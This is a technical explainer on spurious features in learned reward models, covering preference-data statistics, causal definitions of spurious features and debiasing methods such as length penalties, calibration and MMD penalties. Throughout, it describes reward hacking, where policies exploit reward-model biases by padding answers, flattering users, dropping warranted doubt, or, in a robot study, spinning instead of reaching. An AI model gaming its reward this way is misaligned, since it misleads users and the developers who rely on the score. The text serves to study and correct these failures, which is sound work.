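# Removing spurious features from learned reward models when the features are not known in advance

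## Reward models and the features they pick up by mistake

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number rating how good the response is. Developers of language models rely on these scores when no program can check the answer, as with advice, summaries or conversation. They train the reward model on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the response that a person or another model preferred. They then use the scores to train a language model or to choose among its outputs. Training a language model with these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

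A score learned from comparisons also depends on spurious features, which are properties of responses that predict preference in the data but do not themselves make a response better. A reward-model bias is a reward model's systematic preference for or against such a feature. Length is the standard example of a spurious feature, and many corrections deal only with length.

### From comparisons to a score

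To collect preference data, a developer shows an annotator a prompt with two responses and asks which is better. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Annotators often answer on a scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Training usually uses only which response was preferred, not by how much. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, while the open Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million pairs. Some developers have a language model judge the responses instead of a person, and others build pairs automatically, for instance by pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one.

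Each label carries little information. It marks one response as better than another, though both may be wrong. As *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out, the label also omits the reason for the choice. It is the same whether the annotator picked the response for its accuracy, its warmth or its tidy bullet points.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ on prompt $x$ depend only on the gap between their scores:

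$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose one response scores 3 and the other 1. The gap is 2, and the probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt does not change it.

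The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing, over all pairs, the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, so most of the pressure comes from pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

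This loss does not distinguish quality from features that correlate with it. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the time in a dataset. A reward model with no information except length can lower its loss by scoring the longer response in each pair 0.41 higher, since $\sigma(0.41) \approx 0.6$. A better model will rely on length less, but it will still use length wherever it helps to predict the label. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same correlation.

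### Two ways of using the score

The simpler use is best-of-N, which samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This leaves the language model unchanged, but the selection can still strongly favor responses that the reward model overrates. If one response in twenty has a quirk that earns a large undeserved bonus, a batch of 16 contains at least one such response 56% of the time, and a batch of 64 does so 96% of the time.

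The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The model under training is called the policy. Left to maximize the score alone, it can drift into repetition or nonsense that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model from which training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

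The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. It is large when the policy often writes things that the reference policy would almost never write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this.

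This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Responses with zero probability under the reference policy still have zero probability. Among the rest, probability shifts towards responses with higher scores, and it shifts more when $\beta$ is smaller.

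Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy writes a plain one 90% of the time and a padded one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the padded one 2 points higher. The optimal policy then pads 23% of the time with $\beta = 2$, 45% with $\beta = 1$, and 86% with $\beta = 0.5$.

The exponential can turn a small bonus for a spurious feature into a large effect. If a score is the sum of a part that tracks quality and a bonus $b$ for some irrelevant feature, the exponential factor for every response with the feature is multiplied by $\exp(b/\beta)$, whatever the response's quality. A bonus of 0.1 barely shows in the preference data, where it moves an even choice from 50% to 52.5%. At $\beta = 0.02$, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used in a training run for *Reward Bias Substitution*, the same bonus multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^5$, or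 about 148. Real training runs stop short of the exact optimum, but they push in that direction.

Under this formula, the policy depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies.

### Reward hacking and the known biases

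The true reward is the quality that developers want the reward model to measure. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward hacking" to mean that optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor results by the true reward. Lambert writes that the reward model's score typically climbs throughout training, while quality rises for a time, peaks and then falls. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward gets better at producing high-scoring responses even to new prompts, but the score does not reliably measure their quality.

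Researchers at Anthropic observed the divergence in 2022 by splitting a preference dataset in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This check misses spurious preferences that are present in both halves of the data. If the annotators liked long answers, both reward models learn to favor length, and both scores rise as the answers get longer.

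Length is the best documented of these biases. Fein and colleagues had a language model pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. After the padding, an older reward model ranked the correct solution above an incorrect one more often. Several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, did so less often than before the padding. A reward model can therefore be biased for or against a feature, and an attempt to remove one bias can produce the opposite one.

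A reward model with formatting bias may score the same three sentences of advice higher when they are split into bullet points under a bold heading. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines this bias as a preference driven by choices such as Markdown structure (Markdown is a plain-text notation for headings, lists and bold type). *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats a narrower version, a preference for many paragraphs, and measures it by counting line breaks.

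Sycophancy, or agreement with the user, appears when the prompt contains the user's opinion. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggested answer to questions that a reward model had scored correctly. The wrong answer then scored highest in about 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

Reward models also favor a confident tone. When the same researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at ranking those answers above wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. A policy trained on this kind of reward may learn to stop expressing doubt, even when doubt is warranted.

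Most of the published work covers these four features, but researchers keep finding others. *BiasReducer* covers emojis and exclamation marks. Fein and colleagues found one bias related to an answer's position in a list of options and another toward text that resembles the writing style of particular language models. They believe nobody had described either bias in reward models before.

### Causes, confounders and counterfactuals

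Calling a feature spurious is a claim about causes, and a correlation between the feature and the label is not enough to establish that claim. Researchers therefore use terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would happen if something were different. Its basic tool is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

Wang and colleagues draw a causal diagram for reward models. In simplified form, it has four points: a spurious factor such as length, the text (prompt and response), the true reward and the preference label. In the intended chain of arrows, the text determines the true reward, which determines the label. Another arrow runs directly from length to the label, representing an annotator who favours the longer response whatever its merits.

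Length can also predict the label without causing it. Suppose that half of the responses come from a strong model, which writes long and accurate answers, and half from a weak one, which writes short and faulty answers. Even if the annotators care only about accuracy, the longer response will win most of the time, because which model wrote the response affects both length and accuracy. The model is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate without either causing the other. A reward model trained on these labels can therefore learn to favor longer responses even though the annotators had no such preference.

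A mediator lies on the path between a cause and its effect. When a model is uncertain, it adds caveats, the caveats make the response longer, and the annotator rewards the length. Length then mediates the effect of the caveats on the label. Lamparth and colleagues regard length as a mediator for several such mechanisms at once. Length can also contribute to quality directly, since a fuller answer is sometimes better. A correction that removes everything associated with length will therefore remove some of the quality too.

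An intervention sets a variable from outside and lets the rest of the system respond. In the example of the two writers, an experimenter could instruct the strong model to be brief. Its answers would be just as accurate, annotators would still prefer them, and the correlation between length and preference would disappear. Observation alone could not have revealed this, because in the original data the long answers were always the accurate ones. Preference data are observations of this kind, and in general they are not enough to determine which arrows belong in the diagram.

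A counterfactual concerns a single case: what this very response would have been had its length been different and everything that does not depend on length stayed the same. With $T(z)$ for the text as it would have been at length $z$, Wang and colleagues call a reward model counterfactually invariant to length if

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

In general, a score or relationship is invariant to a feature or data source if it stays the same when that feature or source changes. Researchers can't directly observe what a response would be if only one feature changed. For example, cutting a response from 100 words to 50 nearly always removes some content too. In practice, they use a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one response that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature.

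Somebody has to identify the feature before writing such a pair or even drawing the diagram, and often nobody can. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses, and it kept spreading in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal intended to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, this signal tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other responses to the same problem. The habit also appeared in responses without the Nerdy setting. It was not in any catalogue of reward-model biases, and OpenAI's staff looked for it because users had complained of odd verbal tics and a safety researcher had happened to notice the creatures.

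People can easily see a quirk of vocabulary once it is frequent enough, but they might never complain about a slight preference for a certain kind of reasoning or a certain way of leaving things out. Correcting the known biases does not make the others harmless, since a policy that can no longer raise its reward with longer answers may exploit another bias instead. Developers therefore also need a way to deal with spurious features that nobody has listed.

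## What makes a feature spurious, and what preference data cannot tell

To recognize a spurious feature that nobody has listed in advance, a developer needs a definition that applies to any feature. Lamparth and colleagues give two, one about causes and one about averages. Both depend on which features somebody has chosen to measure, such as correctness, length and tone.

Under the causal definition, a feature is spurious if the causal graph has no arrow from it to the true reward. It may still affect the true reward through other measured features. Suppose writing out the steps of a calculation helps a model avoid mistakes, and readers care only about the result. The steps then improve the answer only by making it more likely to be correct. They count as spurious if correctness is one of the measured features, and as relevant otherwise.

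The observational definition holds the prompt and all the other measured features fixed. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if the average true reward

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K\big]$$

is then the same for every value of $\phi_i$. The average runs over the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses on which developers evaluate a reward model, so a feature can be spurious on one set and relevant on another.

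The two definitions classify features the same way only if the audit distribution has enough variety for each feature to change while the others stay fixed. If every correct answer in it is long and every wrong one is short, correctness never varies among answers of the same length, so the observational definition classifies both correctness and length as spurious. Less extreme cases are common. As Lamparth and colleagues note, a very short response has little room for exclamation marks, so their number cannot vary freely at a fixed length.

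There must also be no unmeasured common causes. For example, a skilled writer may both reason well and use headings. If the set includes neither skill nor reasoning, responses with headings have a higher average true reward. Headings then count as relevant under the observational definition, although adding them to a response would not improve it. Finally, effects must not cancel out exactly, a condition statisticians call faithfulness.

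Lamparth and colleagues treat the causal definition as basic and the observational definition as an approximation to it. Preference labels alone cannot establish whether a feature is spurious under either definition, because both refer to the true reward and the labels record only people's choices.

### Confounders, mediators, proxies and partly relevant features

A feature can predict preference for several reasons, and each needs a different correction. A proxy has no effect on the true reward but is correlated with something that does. A partly relevant feature improves responses somewhat but also predicts preference for other reasons.

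| Role | Place in the causal diagram | Example | What a correction should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Affects both a feature and the reward or label | The skill of the model that wrote the response | Compare responses from equally skilled writers |
| Mediator | Lies between a cause and the reward or label | Correctness, between written-out steps and quality | Keep whatever real quality passes through it |
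| Proxy | Has no arrow to the true reward, but correlates with something that does | A list of references that usually accompanies careful research | Reward the research instead of the list |
| Partly relevant feature | Has its own arrow to the true reward, along with other links to preference | Length | Remove only the part that quality does not justify |

Papers on reward models often call all of these confounders. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues) lists topic, style and user objectives as examples. A user's objective can be a confounder, since it shapes both the question and the choice between answers, but style is usually part of the response that the annotator is judging. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) draws surface features as a "spurious mediator" but describes the remedy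 as removing "surface-feature confounding". The distinction matters in practice because holding a confounder fixed removes a bias from an estimate, while holding a mediator fixed removes part of the effect that the analyst wanted to measure.

### Three hard cases

Length is partly relevant because a fuller answer is sometimes better. If the feature set also includes completeness, length may become spurious, since the longer of two equally complete answers is no better. But Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that complete answers often need elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. Few comparisons in the data can then separate the two features. Lamparth and colleagues classify whole features as spurious or relevant, and they generally count a partly relevant feature as relevant. Their classification therefore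 does not flag a policy that drops one bias and starts padding its answers instead.

Wang and colleagues built a dataset in which the user suggests the correct answer but admits to being unsure. They added the opening "Yes, you are right" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, and they treat the phrase as spurious. This is defensible because the phrase doesn't make a correct answer more accurate, though it does resolve the doubt the user expressed. Agreement in substance is harder to classify, because when the user is right, an answer agrees with them exactly when it is correct. A developer therefore needs prompts with mistaken users to tell a preference for agreement from a preference for truth.

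A hedge such as "I'm not certain, but" is useful when the model is unsure and misleading when it is not, and a reader cannot tell which is the case from the text alone. Suppose the true reward is 1 when the hedging matches the model's state and 0 when it does not, and that the model is unsure half the time, whether or not it hedges. Hedged and plain answers then both have an average true reward of 0.5. Hedging is therefore spurious under the observational definition, even though adding or removing a hedge changes the true reward of every answer. The faithfulness assumption rules out exact cancellations like this one. A reward model that was invariant to hedging would match these averages perfectly but give a policy no reason to express doubt when it should. To do better, developers would need to measure the model's uncertainty, for instance by asking it the same question several times and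 checking whether its answers agree.

### What comparisons identify

Suppose that in every training pair the chosen answer is correct, the rejected one is wrong, and the chosen one is 100 words longer. One reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer, regardless of length. Another gives 0.02 points per word, whether or not the answer is correct. Both score the chosen answer 2 points higher, so both assign a probability of 0.88 to its being preferred and have the same loss.

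On a new pair in which the wrong answer is 200 words longer, the first reward model again gives the correct answer a probability of 0.88. The second scores the correct answer 4 points below the wrong answer and gives it a probability of 0.02.

Many mixtures of the two fit the training pairs equally well. A reward model that gives $a$ points for correctness and $b$ points per word has the same loss whenever

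$$a + 100b = 2.$$

On the new pair, the correct answer leads by $a - 200b$, which equals $2 - 300b$. A reward model that gets only a third of its training lead from length scores the two new answers equally. One that gets half from length, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.01$, gives the correct answer a probability of 0.27. Training would push the leads above 2, because the correct answer is always chosen, but multiplying $a$ and $b$ by the same number in every model would still leave the models fitting the training data equally well. A test set with the same pattern would not distinguish them either, since they all rank every pair in it correctly.

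When a dataset does cover a comparison, it determines the gap between the scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar obtain the gap by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula. If annotators choose $y$ over $y'$ with probability $p$, then

$$R(x,y) - R(x,y') = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Adding the same amount $b(x)$ to every score for a prompt changes no gap between scores, so preference data identify the reward only up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. This ambiguity is harmless for training a policy because, in the formula for the optimal policy, the shift multiplies the factor for every response by the same $\exp(b(x)/\beta)$, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The harmful ambiguity is in the gaps between kinds of responses that the data never compare, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

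A million more pairs like those in the example would only repeat the equation $a + 100b = 2$. Even with complete coverage, the labels determine only the score behind the annotators' choices, including any bonus annotators give to length.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) analyzes the problem for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For simplified policies that put weights on a fixed set of features, it shows that training on more data from the same distribution does not remove the reliance on spurious ones. The follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), describes the two mechanisms behind this reliance. Let $\Delta\phi_s$ be the winner's spurious features minus the loser's, and $\Delta\phi_c$ the same difference for the features that matter. In the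 first mechanism, winners have more of a spurious feature on average, so $\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi_s] \neq 0$. In the second, spurious differences tend to accompany relevant ones, so $\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi_s\,\Delta\phi_c^{\top}] \neq 0$, and the spurious feature gains some of the relevant feature's predictive power. Both expectations are properties of the distribution, so adding more pairs from it does not change them.

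### Causal confusion in reward learning

A model shows causal confusion when it relies on features that merely correlate with the causes of an outcome. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem in reward models. The researchers used simulated robots because in simulation the true reward is known exactly. For each of three tasks, they generated 52,326 pairs of robot movements, labelled them using the true reward, and trained a reward model on them. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

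| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones, so the fault was in the learned rewards, not in policy training. In the reaching task, high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun very fast. Few training examples showed this behavior, so accuracy on test pairs similar to the training data did not reveal the problem.

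The feeding task shows that a relevant feature can also mislead. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Most movements in the data approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference in position predicted the labels about as well as the distance did. The reward model learned the signed difference, and the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved reaching but did not help with feeding, where the main error involved an input that the reward model needed.

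Missing information was just as damaging. When Tien and colleagues hid the state of the food from the feeding reward model, the success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information harmed reward learning more than task learning.

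These reward models were small networks trained from scratch, so their failure rates do not carry over to language models. But the study shows that causal confusion can occur without biased annotators, because the labels in the main experiment came from the true reward.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much like the worked example above. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube always had the same color during training. In the task of picking up the cube, a standard reward model ranked 98% of pairs correctly when the colors matched training, but only 54% after the researchers swapped them. With camera images as input, its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so it usually preferred the wrong cube.

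More data of the same kind helped only a little. Hwang and colleagues trained a reward model on two tasks at once and increased the data from 200 to 2,000 pairs per task. With swapped colors, its accuracy rose from 57% to 69% on picking and from 67% to 77% on placing. These gains conflict with their statement that additional samples merely reinforce the reliance on spurious features. Accuracy may have improved because the larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other, so the combined data contained some evidence that color did not matter.

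The reward model improved more when the researchers attached a reason to each label, "the cube is larger", and trained the model to base its preference on the part of its internal representation that matched the reason. With 2,000 pairs per task, accuracy after the color swap reached 91% on picking and 92% on placing. Nobody had to identify color as a spurious feature, but the reason did identify size as the relevant one. The reasons were generated automatically and were always true, whereas a person may give an incomplete reason or not know why they prefer a response.

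### The assumptions behind a causal reading

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out what has to hold before anyone can read preference data causally. For each annotator they imagine a full set of potential outcomes, meaning the label that this person would give to every possible prompt and pair of responses. The data contain only the labels for the pairs that the person actually saw. Three assumptions make it possible to infer the average of the missing labels:

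- **Consistency:** the recorded label is the one that the annotator would give to that prompt and pair.
- **Unconfoundedness:** which pairs a person sees is unrelated to how that person would judge them.
- **Positivity:** every prompt and pair of responses had some chance of appearing.

Unconfoundedness often fails because many datasets let people judge answers to questions they wrote themselves. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. Suppose experts choose the technical answer 80% of the time and other users 30% of the time. If experts wrote 90% of the questions that led to technical answers, people in the data choose those answers 75% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.1. In a population with equal numbers of each group, they would choose them 55% of the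 time, a gap of 0.2. A developer who has recorded each person's expertise can correct for this by comparing experts with experts. If nobody recorded it, expertise is an unobserved confounder, and the developer cannot tell from the labels alone how much of the 1.1 is due to it.

Positivity cannot hold literally, since no dataset contains every possible text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of underlying features determines the reward, and require only that every combination of those features can occur. When annotators differ, every combination must be possible for each type of annotator, a condition known as overlap. The set of features must include every one that affects the reward. This is a demanding assumption when nobody knows all the features, and no test on the preference data can confirm that the set is complete.

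An experiment on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following, tested how weak coverage affects a reward model's accuracy. The true reward gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, and the correlation between the two varied across training sets. On test pairs where the two features were negatively correlated, a standard reward model ranked 64.5% of pairs correctly after training on data with no correlation, but only 57.8% after training on data with a correlation of 0.9. Accuracy on test pairs that resembled the training data stayed between 67.6% and 69.3% at every training correlation. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so training on correlated features is ordinary for a reward model.

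Here the correlation was imperfect, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that unlimited data could in principle separate the two features. This is consistent with the result of Moya and colleagues, which concerns what a standard training method learns from the data rather than what an ideal analysis could extract from it. If the correlation were perfect, even an ideal analysis could not separate the features. In a second experiment, annotators who cared about helpfulness had seen only one kind of prompt and annotators who cared about harmlessness only another. Three reward models, all given the annotator's objective, scored just below 55% when the researchers swapped the prompts between the two groups. Accuracy improved once the training data included some mixed cases.

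### Randomized edits and instrumental variables

Randomized edits create the missing combinations. In the worked example, a developer could take a correct answer, pad a copy of it with 100 words, and ask annotators to compare the two. The reward model that scores only correctness predicts an even split, while the one that scores only length predicts that 88% will choose the padded copy. With 20 annotators, the padded copy would get 10 votes under the first prediction and about 18 under the second.

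Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting such data, in which two responses differ in a single feature. They measure the feature's effect as the average change in the probability that a response is preferred when only that feature changes. This requires edits that change only the intended feature, but language models often change others too when they rewrite text. Researchers must also choose at random which responses to edit, and show both versions to each group of annotators. The edits must cover different kinds of prompts, because an average can hide opposite effects. For example, brevity is worth more in a summary than in a story.

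Even a perfect experiment with annotators measures only how a feature affects their choices. If 18 out of 20 annotators in such an experiment prefer the padded answer, we can conclude that length causes preference, but not that the extra words made the answer better. To find out whether they did, we need a separate measure of the true reward, such as whether readers could solve their problem afterwards.

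An instrumental variable can help when nobody is able to randomize the cause itself. An instrument is a variable that changes the cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and shares no common cause with the outcome. Fokoué suggests using randomly assigned response templates, which fix the format independently of the content, to estimate how response quality affects preference. With $Z$ for the instrument, $D$ for quality and $Y$ for preference, the estimate is

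$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,D)}.$$

The suggested templates do not fit these conditions well. A template changes the format, and annotators may react to the format directly. A template that leaves the content alone hardly changes the quality of the answer, so the denominator is close to zero. Random templates are better suited to measuring how format affects the labels.

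A more plausible instrument for quality would be a coin toss that decides whether the writing model sees a reference solution. Suppose that seeing it raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 70%, and the share of comparisons that these answers win from 45% to 60%. The estimated effect of correctness on the chance of winning is then $0.15/0.30$, or 50 percentage points, for the answers that the solution made correct. But a model that has seen the solution may also write longer or more confident answers. If those changes account for 6 of the 15 points gained, the effect of correctness is only $0.09/0.30$, or 30 percentage points. The data on coin tosses, correctness and labels would be the same in both cases, so the developer would have to know about the other changes and measure them to notice the error.

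## Correcting a feature that has been named

A developer who can measure a spurious feature can adjust the reward model's output scores, change how the model learns, or edit its activations after training. Most early corrections deal with response length, which is easy to measure by counting characters.

### Adjusting the score

The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount $c$ for every character in the response:

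$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - c\,|y|$$

With the common choice of $c = 0.001$, the length penalty subtracts half a point for 500 extra characters. How much this matters depends on the reward model, because reward models use very different scales. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the average gap between good and bad responses was 2.8 points for one reward model that Fein and colleagues tested and 20.2 points for another, so half a point is 18% of the first gap and 2.5% of the second.

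Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead estimate the effect of length from the scores themselves. They assume that each score is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

They first collect the scores and lengths of many responses and fit a smooth curve $\bar r$ that gives the typical score at each length. The fitting method, locally weighted regression, relies mostly on responses of similar length and gives less weight to outliers. They then subtract the part of each gap that the curve predicts:

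$$\hat\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \big(\bar r(|y_1|) - \bar r(|y_2|)\big)$$

Suppose responses of 2,000 characters score 1.8 on average and responses of 1,000 characters score 1.0. If one 2,000-character response scores 3.0 and one 1,000-character response scores 2.5, the longer one leads by 0.5. Calibration subtracts the 0.8 lead expected from length alone, which puts the shorter response ahead by 0.3. This method needs no new labels or training, and Huang and colleagues used it to calibrate 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

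The method assumes that longer responses are no better or worse than shorter ones on average. If 0.3 of the 0.8 points in the example came from long answers being more complete, the two responses should have tied. The curve shows only how scores vary with length, so it cannot separate that 0.3 from the rest.

Across 33 reward models, calibration cut the average strength of the rank correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while a length penalty cut it only to 0.21. Applied on top of a length penalty, calibration raised accuracy on the original RewardBench by 3.11 points on average, and the largest drop for any model was about one point. When Huang and colleagues used calibrated scores instead of the original ones to choose training pairs for two language models, the models' length-adjusted win rates were about 9.5 and 7 points higher.

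A reward model's scores can have almost no correlation with style on one dataset and still depend on style on another. The benchmark RM-Bench pairs correct responses with wrong ones. The correct response is the more elaborate one in Easy comparisons and the plainer one in Hard comparisons, so a reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* applied the calibration to a reward model called FsfairX. Accuracy rose from 50% to 80% on Hard comparisons but fell from 88% to 60% on Easy ones, which means the calibration replaced a strong preference for elaborate responses with a weaker preference for plain ones. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%.

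### Keeping the feature out during training

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried to stop the reward model from learning the preference for length at all. They trained two reward models together as a product of experts, which multiplies the models' predictions. The main expert had 7 billion parameters, while the bias-only expert had 560 million and a higher learning rate, since small models that learn fast tend to pick up crude patterns. They also added random noise to the bias-only expert's input, which blurred the meaning of the text but left its length intact. After training, they used only the main expert.

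In the usual form of this method, multiplying the two experts' predictions amounts to adding their score gaps. Suppose the bias-only expert scores the longer response 2 points higher, and the main expert still scores both responses equally. If the longer response won, the combined model gives the label a probability of 0.88, and the gradient on the main expert's score gap is small. If the shorter one won, the probability is 0.12 and the gradient is about seven times as large. The main expert therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the shorter response won.

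In one experiment, reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model made a policy's responses 34% longer, while training with the main expert made them 14% longer. Human judges preferred the main expert's policy in 57% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. But the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.18 to 0.14. In tests with experts of different sizes, the bias-only expert's accuracy rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion, just below the main expert's accuracy each time. A small model can detect length as easily as a large one, so the larger bias-only experts had probably learned something about quality as well as length.

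ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) gives a single reward model two outputs. According to Wang and colleagues, these are linear heads that separate length from content quality, and reinforcement learning uses only the quality head.

### From counterfactual invariance to a penalty

Counterfactual invariance gives these methods an exact goal, which is that changing only the spurious feature should leave the score the same. Veitch and colleagues introduced the concept in 2021. Let $T$ be the prompt and response, $Z$ the spurious feature, and $T^{Z,\perp}$ the part of $T$ that $Z$ does not causally affect. In their definition, a score is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ exactly when it depends on $T^{Z,\perp}$ alone.

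Nobody can observe $T^{Z,\perp}$ directly, and accurate counterfactual pairs are hard to write. Wang and colleagues therefore use a consequence of invariance that they can check on ordinary data. In their causal diagram, $T^{Z,\perp}$ is statistically independent of $Z$. Any score that depends only on $T^{Z,\perp}$ must then be independent of $Z$ too:

$$r(T) \perp\!\!\!\perp Z$$

For length, this means that short and long responses must have the same distribution of scores.

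Independence is necessary for invariance under this diagram, but not sufficient. Suppose half the prompts ask for stories and half for calculations, and half the responses of each kind are long. A reward model gives long stories 1 point and short ones 0, and short calculations 1 point and long ones 0. Half the long responses then score 1, and so do half the short ones, so the score is independent of length. Yet changing any response from long to short, or from short to long, would change its score.

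A good reward model can also fail the condition. In the earlier example of two writers, the long answers were always the accurate ones. A reward model that scored only accuracy would be counterfactually invariant to length but would still score the long answers higher. The diagram excludes this case because it is drawn with no common cause of length and the rest of the text. Where there is such a cause, enforcing independence penalizes the reward model for rewarding accuracy.

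Wang and colleagues enforce the condition with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ. MMD is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of any function from a chosen family. Suppose all short responses score 1, while half of the long ones score 0 and half score 2. The average score is 1 in both groups, but the average squared score is 1 for the short responses and 2 for the long ones, so MMD detects the difference if the family includes the square of the score.

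To apply the measure to length, they sort responses into bins and add a penalty for differences between the bins to the usual training loss:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The unconditional version compares all responses at once. A conditional version applies the penalty separately to the chosen and the rejected responses, so it does not push the scores of the two groups together.

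The researchers tested both versions on four biases, training a policy with reinforcement learning each time:

- **Agreement.** This test used the dataset in which "Yes, you are right" usually opens the chosen response. With an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses to 93% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 63% and the conditional one to 20%. Since the user was always right, the test could not reveal whether the policy would agree with a mistake.
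- **Length.** Policies trained with either penalty generally won more comparisons than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. As $\lambda$ increased, the reward model ranked shorter responses higher.
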